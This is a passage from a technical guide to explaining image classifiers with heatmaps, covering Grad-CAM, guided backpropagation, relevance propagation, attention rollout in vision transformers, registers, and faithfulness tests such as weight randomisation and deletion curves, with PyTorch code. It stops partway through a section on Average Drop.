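| The channel's average over many pictures | the effect of this picture's difference from a typical one | a flat map is itself unusual |
| Noise with the usual mean and spread | the same, averaged over random values | neighbouring positions and related channels no longer match |
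| Activations from another picture | the difference between the two pictures | the result depends on the second picture |

Suppose a channel has a class weight of 0.3, an average activation of 2.6 on this picture, and an average of 2.0 over all pictures. Setting the channel to zero lowers the logit by 0.78, but setting it to its usual average lowers the logit by only 0.18. The larger drop includes a response that occurs in the channel for almost every picture.

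Setting a channel to zero is a natural way to remove it after a ReLU, which often outputs zero. Before a ReLU, activations can be negative, so zeroing a channel can strengthen it. At `layer4.2.conv3`, for example, it would raise an activation of −3 to 0.

Similar choices arise when the method changes the picture. Score-CAM's masks fade the picture to black, or to the average colour if it has been normalised. Methods such as `LayerConductance` track how the score changes from a baseline picture to the real one. Captum's *Layer Attribution* gives zero as their default baseline, but the user can supply another number or a whole picture.

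Unnatural activations matter least at layer4 of ResNet-50 when the score is a logit, because removing a channel then subtracts exactly that channel's contribution to the logit. At earlier layers, unnatural activations can affect the later ReLUs in unexpected ways. Repeating the test with a second replacement value is a quick check at these layers. If the ranking of the channels changes a lot, the heatmap depends on the replacement value as well as the image.

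### Guided backpropagation clips the gradient

Guided backpropagation produces a map at the full resolution of the picture by running the backward pass all the way to the pixels. At each ReLU, the ordinary gradient passes through only if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive. An older method, DeconvNet, checks only the gradient. The table shows what each one passes on:

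| ReLU's input | Gradient from later layers | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full backward hook can do this by returning a clipped `grad_input`:

```python
def clip(module, grad_input, grad_output):
    return (grad_input[0].clamp(min=0),)

handles = []
for m in model.modules():
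    if isinstance(m, torch.nn.ReLU):
        m.inplace = False                # these hooks fail on in-place layers
        handles.append(m.register_full_backward_hook(clip))
try:
    x = image.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    guided = torch.autograd.grad(model(x)[0, k], x)[0]   # (1, 3, 224, 224)
finally:
    for h in handles:
        h.remove()
```

If the network applies some ReLUs as functions rather than modules, the hooks don't run for them, and the result mixes guided and ordinary gradients without raising an error. If the hooks aren't removed, every Grad-CAM map computed afterwards for a layer before a hooked ReLU will also use clipped gradients.

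Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this image by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. The product looks specific to the class because Grad-CAM selects a coarse area, and sharp because guided backpropagation fills that area with fine lines. A clearly drawn whisker therefore doesn't show that the whisker mattered more than anything else in the same area.

### Why the edges appear for every class

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. The analysis starts with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a linear layer. For each patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the kernels that responded to it, each multiplied by its class weight.

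Suppose a patch is two numbers, (1, 0), and the kernels (1, 1) and (1, −1) both respond to it. Adding the kernels gives (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The ordinary gradient instead multiplies the kernels by class weights, which can be negative, before adding them. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, it gives (0, 1), which doesn't resemble the patch.

Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights. With two kernels, this would leave (0.5, 0.5), but with hundreds of kernels the components perpendicular to the patch mostly cancel, so the sum points towards the patch. A different set of weights is positive for another class, but their sum points in nearly the same direction.

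Small kernels help because a few hundred can cover most of the possible directions. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network with 64 kernels reconstructed the image better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

During training, many kernels in the first layer learn to respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the picture. Later convolutions filter out more of the background, leaving a clean drawing of the main outlines. In VGG-16, the class has little influence on this drawing because the kernels do most of the filtering.

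Nie and colleagues checked this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures by comparing the maps for two random classes. The ordinary gradients differed much more than the guided ones. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The ordinary gradient changed a lot, but the guided image hardly changed.

Desai and Ramaswamy interpret a similar result in the opposite way. They altered a picture of a boxer dog until VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%, and Ablation-CAM still highlighted the dog, which they describe as robustness. That makes sense if the goal is to find the dog, but a map that barely changes when the model's output changes this much is less useful for explaining that output.

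Guided backpropagation still does reasonably well on some tests. In Schulz and colleagues' tile test on ResNet-50, it scored 0.491, compared with 0.287 for a map of the ordinary gradient's size. One likely reason is that most ImageNet pictures have one main object with strong outlines, so a method that redraws outlines will often find the right area. It does much worse on randomisation tests, which replace the trained weights with random ones.

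### Relevance propagation replaces the gradient rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the activations of the layer before, then repeats this back to the pixels. Each activation's share depends on its contribution, which is the activation times the weight connecting it to the next layer. If aᵢ is an input to a layer and Rⱼ is the relevance of output j, the basic rule is:

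Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ · wᵢⱼ / Σₘ aₘ · wₘⱼ) · Rⱼ

For example, suppose an output has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three inputs. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 3, 1 and −2. The α=1, β=0 rule, a common alternative, counts only the positive contributions and gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Both rules preserve the total relevance of 2.

In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient × activation, apart from how it treats constants. LRP therefore differs mainly because of its modified rules. Counting only positive contributions gives cleaner maps but removes the evidence against a class, much as guided backpropagation does.

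With hooks, the procedure has four parts:

1. A forward hook saves each layer's input.
2. The backward pass starts with the logit's value instead of 1, so it carries relevance instead of gradients.
3. At each convolutional or linear layer, a backward hook ignores PyTorch's `grad_input`, divides the relevance according to the chosen rule, and returns the result.
4. At each ReLU, a hook passes the relevance back unchanged.

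ResNet-50 makes this harder because the addition at the end of each block has no module to hook. PyTorch's normal rule copies the whole gradient to both branches. For relevance, this would double the total at every block, multiplying it by up to 65,536 over 16 blocks. The addition needs its own rule, which splits the relevance according to what each branch contributed. Schulz and colleagues reported no LRP results for ResNet-50 in 2020 because they knew of no PyTorch implementation that handled skip connections.

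On VGG-16, the choice of rule made a visible difference. In the bounding-box test, the α=1, β=0 rule put 39.7% of the brightest pixels inside the box, compared with 44.1% for another setting and 39.9% for Grad-CAM.

Relevance-CAM stops propagating relevance at a chosen layer and uses the relevance there to weight the feature maps. Eshghi and colleagues report that on ResNet-50 it outperformed Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ at early layers, where gradients tend to be noisy. It still needs a suitable propagation rule for every operation after the target layer, and transformers need further rules for attention.

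## Vision transformers

The methods so far treat a layer's output as a stack of feature maps. A layer in a vision transformer (ViT) outputs a list of token vectors instead, so the user has to rebuild the maps first. This takes four lines of code, but choosing a layer where the maps still affect the score is harder.

### From patches to tokens

ViT-B/16, a common size of vision transformer, cuts a 224×224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A linear layer turns the 768 numbers in each patch into 768 new values, called a token, and the network adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence of tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image.

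Twelve blocks then process the 197 tokens. Each block begins with attention, which mixes them. Linear layers give every token a query q, a key k and a value v, and the weight of token j in the update of token i is:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

Here d is the length of a query. The update is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, the weighted sum of the values. Twelve heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, do this in parallel. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each start with a normalisation layer (`norm1` and `norm2`) and add their result to their input, like a ResNet block.

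*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) describes two standard ways to compute a class score. The classifier uses either the final class token or the average of the final patch tokens.

In a ViT, attention lets every token depend on the whole image from the first block onwards, whereas the receptive field in a convolutional network starts small. Only training keeps a ViT token tied to the patch it came from.

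### Turning tokens back into maps

Swin, another transformer, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring tokens between stages. It ends with 49 tokens and has no class token. These are the steps for both models:

| Step | ViT-B/16 | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| The hook returns | B×197×768 | B×49×768 |
| Drop the class token | B×196×768 | nothing to drop |
| Reshape to a grid | B×14×14×768 | B×7×7×768 |
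| Move channels first | B×768×14×14 | B×768×7×7 |

```python
def to_maps(x, extra=1):                 # extra=0 for Swin
    x = x[:, extra:]                     # drop the class token
    side = int(x.shape[1] ** 0.5)        # 14, or 7 for Swin
    x = x.reshape(x.shape[0], side, side, x.shape[2])
    return x.permute(0, 3, 1, 2)         # channels first
```

The gradients must be reshaped in the same way as the activations. pytorch-grad-cam reshapes both if the user passes a reshaping function as `reshape_transform`. Recent versions of timm already return Swin's output as B×7×7×768, so the function only needs to move the channel dimension ahead of the spatial ones.

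Two mistakes in converting the tokens to a feature map raise no error. Reshaping B×196×768 directly to B×768×14×14 gives the right shape but scrambles channels and positions. Dropping the last token instead of the first puts the class token in the top-left corner and shifts the remaining patches one cell along.

Some models have more than one extra token. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* mentions the distillation token in DeiT, a ViT trained partly to copy another network. MMPretrain stores the number of extra tokens as `num_extra_tokens`, and timm stores it as `num_prefix_tokens`.

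### Why the heatmap is blank

Grad-CAM gives an empty heatmap for a class-token classifier if the target layer is the last block, the obvious choice. The logit depends only on the final class token, so its gradient with respect to the final patch tokens is exactly zero, and so are all of Grad-CAM's channel weights.

Patch tokens have their last chance to affect the class token in the final block's attention. The MLP after it handles each token separately, so hooks on that block's `norm2`, MLP or output all fail. The remedy in pytorch-grad-cam's *Class Activation Map methods implemented in Pytorch* is to hook the normalisation layer before the attention:

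```python
target_layer = vit.blocks[-1].norm1
```

A hook on the last block's `norm1` captures all the remaining influence of the patch tokens on the prediction, because the block's skip connection carries them only to outputs that the classifier doesn't use. In earlier blocks, the skip connection also carries them to later attention layers. A hook on an earlier `norm1` would miss that route, so the block's output is a better target.

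The class token's gradient isn't zero, so a test for missing gradients must check only the patch tokens, `grads[:, 1:]`. Gradient-free methods can't be checked this way. Eigen-CAM, for example, produces a normal-looking map from the last block's output even though the patch tokens there can't affect the score.

If the classifier averages the patch tokens, the gradient at the final layer reaches all of them. Swin normalises its 49 final tokens, averages them and applies a linear layer, so the gradient at the final normalisation layer is the class weight divided by 49 at every position. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore agree, as they do on ResNet-50. MMPretrain and *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* both use this layer for Swin.

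A hook on `norm1` in Swin's last block, the layer that PyPI lists, doesn't capture the tokens that the skip connection carries straight to the average. This may partly explain Cai's poor results at that layer. RefineCAM's poor results on Swin may have a similar cause.

A classifier can also use both kinds of token, as in one of the standard heads for DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, which concatenates the class token with the average of the patch tokens. With this head, a map computed from the last layer's output isn't blank, but it leaves out the information that the class token has already collected from the patches. At the output of the second-to-last block, the patch tokens can still affect the prediction through both the class token and the average, so a map computed there includes both effects.

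### Raw attention is not an attribution

The class token's row of attention weights has one number per patch, so it can be displayed as a heatmap, but the heatmap is the same for every class. It can't show evidence against a class because the weights are never negative, and it ignores the values that the weights multiply.

Suppose the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.6 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. If patch 1's value raises the beagle logit by 0.1 per unit of weight and patch 2's raises it by 4, their contributions are 0.06 and 0.8. The attention map would show patch 1 as three times as bright as patch 2, even though patch 2 contributes more to the logit.

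By the last block, each token also contains material from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace this mixing back to the input. It averages the heads in each block, adds the identity matrix I for the skip connection, and multiplies the blocks together:

R₀ = I,  Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁

The heatmap is the class token's row of the final R, without its first entry.

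For example, take two blocks and two patches. In the second block the class token's weights are 0.2 for itself, 0.6 for patch 1 and 0.2 for patch 2. These are the weights in the first block:

| Token being updated | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Patch 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Rollout assigns shares of 0.28 to patch 1 and 0.30 to patch 2. The threefold difference disappears because much of the content in patch 1's token came from patch 2.

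Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and the target class. It also assumes that attention and the skip connection each have a weight of ½, though their real balance varies. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of exactly how the network's hidden states evolve.

Tests mostly support these doubts. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches in order of importance and in reverse, and measured the gap between the two score curves. On ImageNet, the gap was 0.27 for rollout, 0.34 for relevance propagation and 0.38 for BiCAM, the method the paper proposes. On a two-class version of the VOC dataset, it was 0.15 for rollout and 0.40 for relevance propagation.

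*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that attention rollout on a small ViT had less than half the deletion score of the convolutional networks it was compared with (lower is better). But the comparison changes both the model and the attribution method, and a ViT whose confidence drops easily when pixels are removed would score well with many attribution maps.

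### Relevance through attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the attention weights with something that depends on the class:

Āₗ = I + average over heads of ReLU( Gₗ ⊙ Sₗ )

R₀ = I,  Rₗ = Āₗ Rₗ₋₁

G is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the attention weights A, S is the relevance that LRP assigns to those weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A later version by the same group replaces S with A, so it doesn't need special propagation rules.

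The gradient measures how strongly each attention weight affects the class logit, which raw attention leaves out. In the beagle example, the gradients for the two weights are 0.1 and 4, so G ⊙ A gives the correct contributions of 0.06 and 0.8.

This listing computes the simpler version for a timm model. PyTorch's fast attention routine doesn't expose the attention weights, so the code turns it off first.

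```python
import timm, torch

vit = timm.create_model("vit_base_patch16_224", pretrained=True).eval()
attn = []
for block in vit.blocks:
    block.attn.fused_attn = False
    block.attn.attn_drop.register_forward_hook(
        lambda module, args, out: attn.append(out))   # append returns None

attn.clear()                                          # before every image
z = vit(image)                                        # prepared for this model
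grads = torch.autograd.grad(z[0, z[0].argmax()], attn)
R = torch.eye(197)
for a, g in zip(attn, grads):
    R = R + (g * a).relu().mean(dim=1)[0] @ R
heat = R[0, 1:].detach().reshape(14, 14)
```

For rollout, the line in the loop becomes `R = 0.5 * (a.mean(dim=1)[0] + torch.eye(197)) @ R`.

The method discards negative contributions before combining the blocks, as LayerCAM does with negative gradients. It also treats each MLP as if it passed tokens on unchanged.

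AttnLRP goes further and propagates relevance through every operation. It gives half of the relevance of an attention output to the weights and half to the values. For the softmax, with inputs zⱼ and outputs aⱼ, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give a rule that simplifies to:

R(zⱼ) = zⱼ · ( R(aⱼ) − aⱼ · Σₖ R(aₖ) )

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, compared these methods by the percentage of each heatmap that fell inside the object's bounding box:

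| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 55.3 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| AttnLRP | 60.8 | 68.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| LeGrad | 80.1 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 82.3 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 80.8 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| DAVE | 78.6 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

LeGrad computes gradients with respect to the attention maps in each layer and sums them across layers. DAVE holds the attention weights fixed during the backward pass, which removes the part of the gradient that comes from changes in those weights. It then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image.

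The 2021 method performs well here, but AttnLRP scored higher on ViT-B under a second, pointing-based measure (58.4 against 55.0), so their ranking depends on the measure used.

### Grad-CAM on current backbones

Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures with exact object outlines. They measured how often the map's peak fell inside the object's box, what share of the map fell on the object itself, and how much the map changed when they altered the picture slightly (lower is better):

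| Method and network | Peak in box | Share on object | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM, ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++, ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |
| Rollout, ViT-B/16 | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP, ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM, Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.70 |

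With the right target layer, Grad-CAM locates objects almost as well on a ViT as on ResNet-50, though its maps are much less stable. Rollout is the most stable method in the table because its maps are nearly uniform and have little room to change, but it is barely better than chance at locating the object.

Grad-CAM++ does badly on the ViT. Nishankar and colleagues blame its higher-order derivatives, which they argue become erratic when attention links all the tokens. A simpler cause may be the weight's formula, which divides by 2 + S·g, where S is the sum of a channel's activations and g is the gradient. Activations can be negative after a normalisation layer, so S·g can come close to −2 and make the weight enormous. This would also fit the pattern of failures in a rerun on 100 pictures, where the median change was only 2.0 but the worst was 523.

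EfficientViT uses a form of attention that omits softmax and needs less compute. Its final features vary about half as much across the image as Swin's (the ratio of spread to average is 0.29, against 0.56 for Swin), and Grad-CAM's peak often lands on the background. A method's good result on one transformer is weak evidence that it will work well on another. Across the eight networks, the average correlation between the rankings of the methods was only 0.35.

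### High-norm tokens in the background

Attention maps from large ViTs often have a few very bright spots in plain background areas, such as empty sky or a blank wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these spots to tokens with abnormally large norms. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

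Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what they contained. The classifiers identified the patch's position 41.7% of the time from normal tokens, but only 22.8% of the time from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were better for predicting the image's class, with 79.1% accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types, compared with 17.1% for normal tokens. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

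A bright spot in the sky can therefore correctly show where the class token got its information and still be misleading, because the information at that position didn't come from the sky. Covering that patch of sky and checking whether the score changes is a direct way to test whether the sky itself matters.

High-norm tokens can also spoil a class activation map. If a token's values are ten times the usual size, its cell can be much brighter than all the others once the map is rescaled. Hooking `norm1` reduces this effect because normalisation brings the tokens to similar lengths, but it doesn't restore the local content those tokens have lost. Plotting `x[:, 1:].norm(dim=-1)` for a block's output shows where the unusual tokens are.

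The norm plot won't reveal every attention spike. *SinkPruner* (2026) found that spikes in the image encoders of multimodal models consistently matched high-norm tokens, but *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found spikes in DINOv2-L at tokens with ordinary norms. It also found high-norm tokens in small models such as OpenCLIP-B, whereas Darcet and colleagues had mainly linked these tokens to large model size. In Swin, they clustered on meaningful parts of the image, so the usual interpretation doesn't apply there.

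### Registers

Darcet and colleagues removed the visible spots by training the network with extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the classifier ignores. One register was enough to remove the spots, but they chose to use four. With registers, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. *ViT-5* (2026), a recent redesign of the ViT, includes four registers by default. For models with four registers, `to_maps` needs `extra=5`.

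*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows how to get a similar effect without retraining. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found that fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 seemed to drive the high norms. They added one blank token, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set that neuron to zero at every other token. A forward hook can make this kind of edit. Zeroing the neurons without copying their activations cut accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the stored information.

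Adding the token increased the overlap between OpenCLIP's attention maps and object outlines from 34.7% to 40.0% without changing its accuracy. On DINOv2, overlap rose only from 38.3% to 38.9%. The version with trained registers scored 33.9%, so cleaner-looking attention doesn't guarantee better overlap.

Shi and colleagues argue that high norms are only a symptom. They compared each final patch token with the class token. The most similar patch was on the object in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, using its averaged features in place of a class token, but in only 42.7% for a ViT and 41.5% for a ViT with registers. Removing the most similar half of the patches hardly affected accuracy. In their account, training with one label per image lets attention spread information about the object into the background, where there are more tokens to hold it. Restricting all attention to small windows in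 a smaller ViT raised the share of images with the most similar patch on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, tested how much DINOv2-small depends on register tokens and on high-norm patch tokens. They split the model's activations into features and removed the five most active ones. The similarity between the original and altered representations fell by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm tokens.

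The contrast is less informative than it looks. Removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect (47.05%), so the choice of features hardly mattered. DINOv2-small also has no real outliers, according to both Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, and these may be fairly ordinary.

### Explaining a match with a text prompt

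CLIP and its open version, OpenCLIP, have no fixed list of classes. One network turns the picture into a vector f, another turns a prompt such as "a dog" into a vector t, and the score is their cosine similarity:

s = f · t / (‖f‖ ‖t‖)

The predicted class is the prompt with the highest score. Eshghi and colleagues list this kind of text-conditioned similarity among the targets that a heatmap can explain, and in code it takes the place of the logit:

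```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

f = F.normalize(clip.encode_image(image), dim=-1)
t = F.normalize(clip.encode_text(prompts), dim=-1).detach()   # "a dog", "a cat"
s = (f @ t.T)[0]
score = s[0]                 # or s[0] - s[1], for dog rather than cat
```

With a single prompt, the heatmap shows what raises the image's match with that wording, including anything in the picture that fits most captions. Subtracting a second prompt's score or applying softmax works as it does for classes. So with softmax, adding "a wolf" to the list of prompts can change the heatmap for "a dog". The figure caption should therefore give the exact wording of every prompt.

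For the ViT versions of CLIP, the target layer is again the normalisation layer before the last attention layer, because the image vector comes from the class token. OpenAI's original code puts the token dimension before the batch dimension, so the hook returns a 197×B×768 tensor and the user has to swap the first two dimensions before calling `to_maps`.

Some people skip the gradient and compare each final patch token directly with the prompt. The resulting map can't be an attribution of the score, because the final patch tokens don't affect the score in these models. The tokens also do poorly at locating the object. In Shi and colleagues' test, the patch most similar to OpenCLIP's class token was on the object in 39.8% of images, and in 37.6% when the model had registers.

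## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A heatmap that highlights the dog in an image may not show what the classifier used. Eshghi and colleagues define faithfulness as whether the highlighted evidence matters to the model's output, and localisation as whether it lines up with human-drawn boxes or outlines. Measuring faithfulness requires changing the model or the image and observing the effect. Changing the model takes less work, so it makes sense to do that first.

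### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared each method's map for a trained network with its map for the same network after replacing the weights with random numbers. If the two maps look alike, the method depends very little on what the network learned and can't help anyone debug the model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly uses cascading randomisation, which starts at the output and works back towards the pixels, randomising the weights of one more block at each step. This takes 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The paper also randomises single layers while keeping the rest intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

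The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. This fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues, which concluded that guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the input image. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced images very similar to these maps.

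With gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, but the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Where a pixel is 0, the product is 0 whatever the gradient, so for a handwritten digit on a black background, even random gradients produce a map that shows the digit.

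The result can also depend on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM passes, but on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth enlargements of a coarse grid, so any two of them share a lot of local structure.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected, while guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit in the image. This test requires training a new model, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on small greyscale datasets.

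This listing runs the cascading test on ResNet-50. It uses the `heatmap` function from the section on weighting feature maps, and the model, images and classes from the batch listing.

```python
import copy
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

def grad_cam(net, images, classes):
    saved = {}
    def save(module, args, output):
        output.requires_grad_(True)
        saved["maps"] = output
    handle = net.layer4.register_forward_hook(save)
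    try:
        total = net(images).gather(1, classes[:, None]).sum()
        grads = torch.autograd.grad(total, saved["maps"])[0]
    finally:
        handle.remove()
    return heatmap(saved["maps"].detach(), grads, "Grad-CAM")

before = grad_cam(model, images, classes)
broken = copy.deepcopy(model)                  # keeps the original intact
for name in ["fc", "layer4", "layer3", "layer2", "layer1", "bn1", "conv1"]:
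    for m in getattr(broken, name).modules():
        if hasattr(m, "reset_parameters"):
            m.reset_parameters()
    after = grad_cam(broken, images, classes)  # same classes as before
    rho = torch.tensor([spearmanr(a.flatten(), b.flatten())[0]
                        for a, b in zip(before, after)])
    print(name, rho.mean().item(), rho.abs().mean().item())
```

The code prints both the average correlation and the average absolute correlation, because strong positive and negative correlations can average out to zero. Randomising only `fc` leaves the feature maps unchanged but weights them randomly. Suppose two channels have activations of 4 and 2 on a dog, and 1 and 1 on the grass. Weights of 0.3 and −0.1 give 1.0 on the dog and 0.2 on the grass, while weights of −0.3 and 0.1 give −1.0 and −0.2. The dog is therefore the highest point of one map and the lowest point of the other.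 After a ReLU, the second map is blank, but the first still looks like a good explanation.

For 49 unrelated values, the second number would be about 0.12. Neighbouring positions in real maps have similar values, so the number expected by chance is somewhat higher.

### What a pass is worth

*AgroVisNet* and a similar paper on sign language, both discussed below, show their randomised Grad-CAM maps only as pictures, although Adebayo and colleagues warned against judging this test by eye. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.278 between its masks for a trained network and a fully randomised one, measured on 100 ImageNet pictures. After thresholding, the regions the masks selected overlapped by only 4%. The overlap is clearly low, but the correlation is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the correlation between masks for two unrelated photographs.

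Some methods still fail the randomisation test badly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps from SplitLRP, a form of relevance propagation, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the maps made before randomisation. The paper treats the test as complementary to others because the test has known shortcomings.

One shortcoming of the test is that its result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. It compared models trained on different labels, such as the digit or the shape, with a random network. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because its maps focused on the object that determined the label. Its failure in 2018 may therefore be partly due to the use of ordinary photographs, which often have just one main object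 to outline.

Similarity can also fall too early in the test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation for integrated gradients (a relative of gradient × input) fell to about zero when only the last layer was random, and stayed there. After that, the test can't show whether the map depends on earlier layers. The paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Noise lowers the similarity by itself, so a noisy method can pass easily. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a 2024 fix by Hedström and colleagues, who average the results over noisy copies of the picture to make them more stable.

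*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a randomised network as the null hypothesis, so a finding counts only if it is stronger than what the same method finds in a random network. It also suggests comparisons with networks closer to the trained one, such as a network with one randomised block or a partly trained checkpoint, and calls ruling out this kind of artefact a minimal requirement. Grad-CAM meets this requirement but still highlighted the strip that the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues could not use. A method that fails is a poor choice for debugging, and one that passes still needs testing on images.

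### Deletion, insertion and ROAD

Perturbation tests change the picture in the order given by the heatmap and record the class score. Deletion removes the most important parts first, so the score should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important parts first, so the score should rise quickly. Both tests report the area under the score curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

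Suppose a model gives a picture a probability of 0.90 for "beagle". The picture has four equal tiles, and the heatmap ranks them head, body, grass, sky. These are made-up probabilities after removing some of the tiles:

| Tiles removed | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The deletion curve is the middle column. Joining its points with straight lines gives an area of:

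¼ × (½ × 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + ½ × 0.01) = 0.25

The last column, read from the bottom up, is the insertion curve. Removing the sky, grass and body is the same as inserting only the head, which gives 0.50. The area under this curve is 0.66. This shortcut works only when both tests fill the missing tiles with the same thing.

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, uses both columns. It subtracts the score after removing the most important pixels from the score after removing equally many of the least important, and averages the difference over several amounts:

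ROAD = average of (0.90 − 0.40), (0.80 − 0.10) and (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.55

A random map should score about 0, and a map that ranks pixels in reverse order of importance has a negative score. Domeniconi and colleagues remove 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. ROAD fills each gap with a blend of the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which avoids some of the artefacts caused by filling it with a single colour.

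The listing below computes deletion and insertion for one picture, using `image`, `k`, `maps` and `grads` from the single-image listing. It removes whole tiles that match the 7×7 grid. *NObSP* (2026) also deletes regions when it tests class activation maps, because removing single pixels doesn't suit their coarse resolution.

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def areas(order, blank):                     # 49 tile numbers, best first
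    keep = torch.ones(50, 1, 7, 7)
    for n, tile in enumerate(order):
        keep[n + 1:, 0, tile // 7, tile % 7] = 0
    keep = F.interpolate(keep, size=224, mode="nearest")
    with torch.no_grad():
        deleted = model(keep * image + (1 - keep) * blank)
        inserted = model((1 - keep) * image + keep * blank)
    return [torch.trapezoid(z.softmax(dim=1)[:, k], dx=1 / 49).item()
            for z in (deleted, inserted)]

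cam = heatmap(maps, grads, "Grad-CAM")[0]
print(areas(cam.flatten().argsort(descending=True).tolist(), 0.0))
print(areas(torch.randperm(49).tolist(), 0.0))     # random order
```

Setting `blank` to 0.0 fills the gaps with the average colour. Passing a blurred copy of the picture instead shows how much the result depends on the fill.

### Average Drop and its denominator

Average Drop multiplies the picture by the heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and measures how much of the score is lost. If Y is the score for the full picture and O is the score for the masked one, the drop for one picture is:

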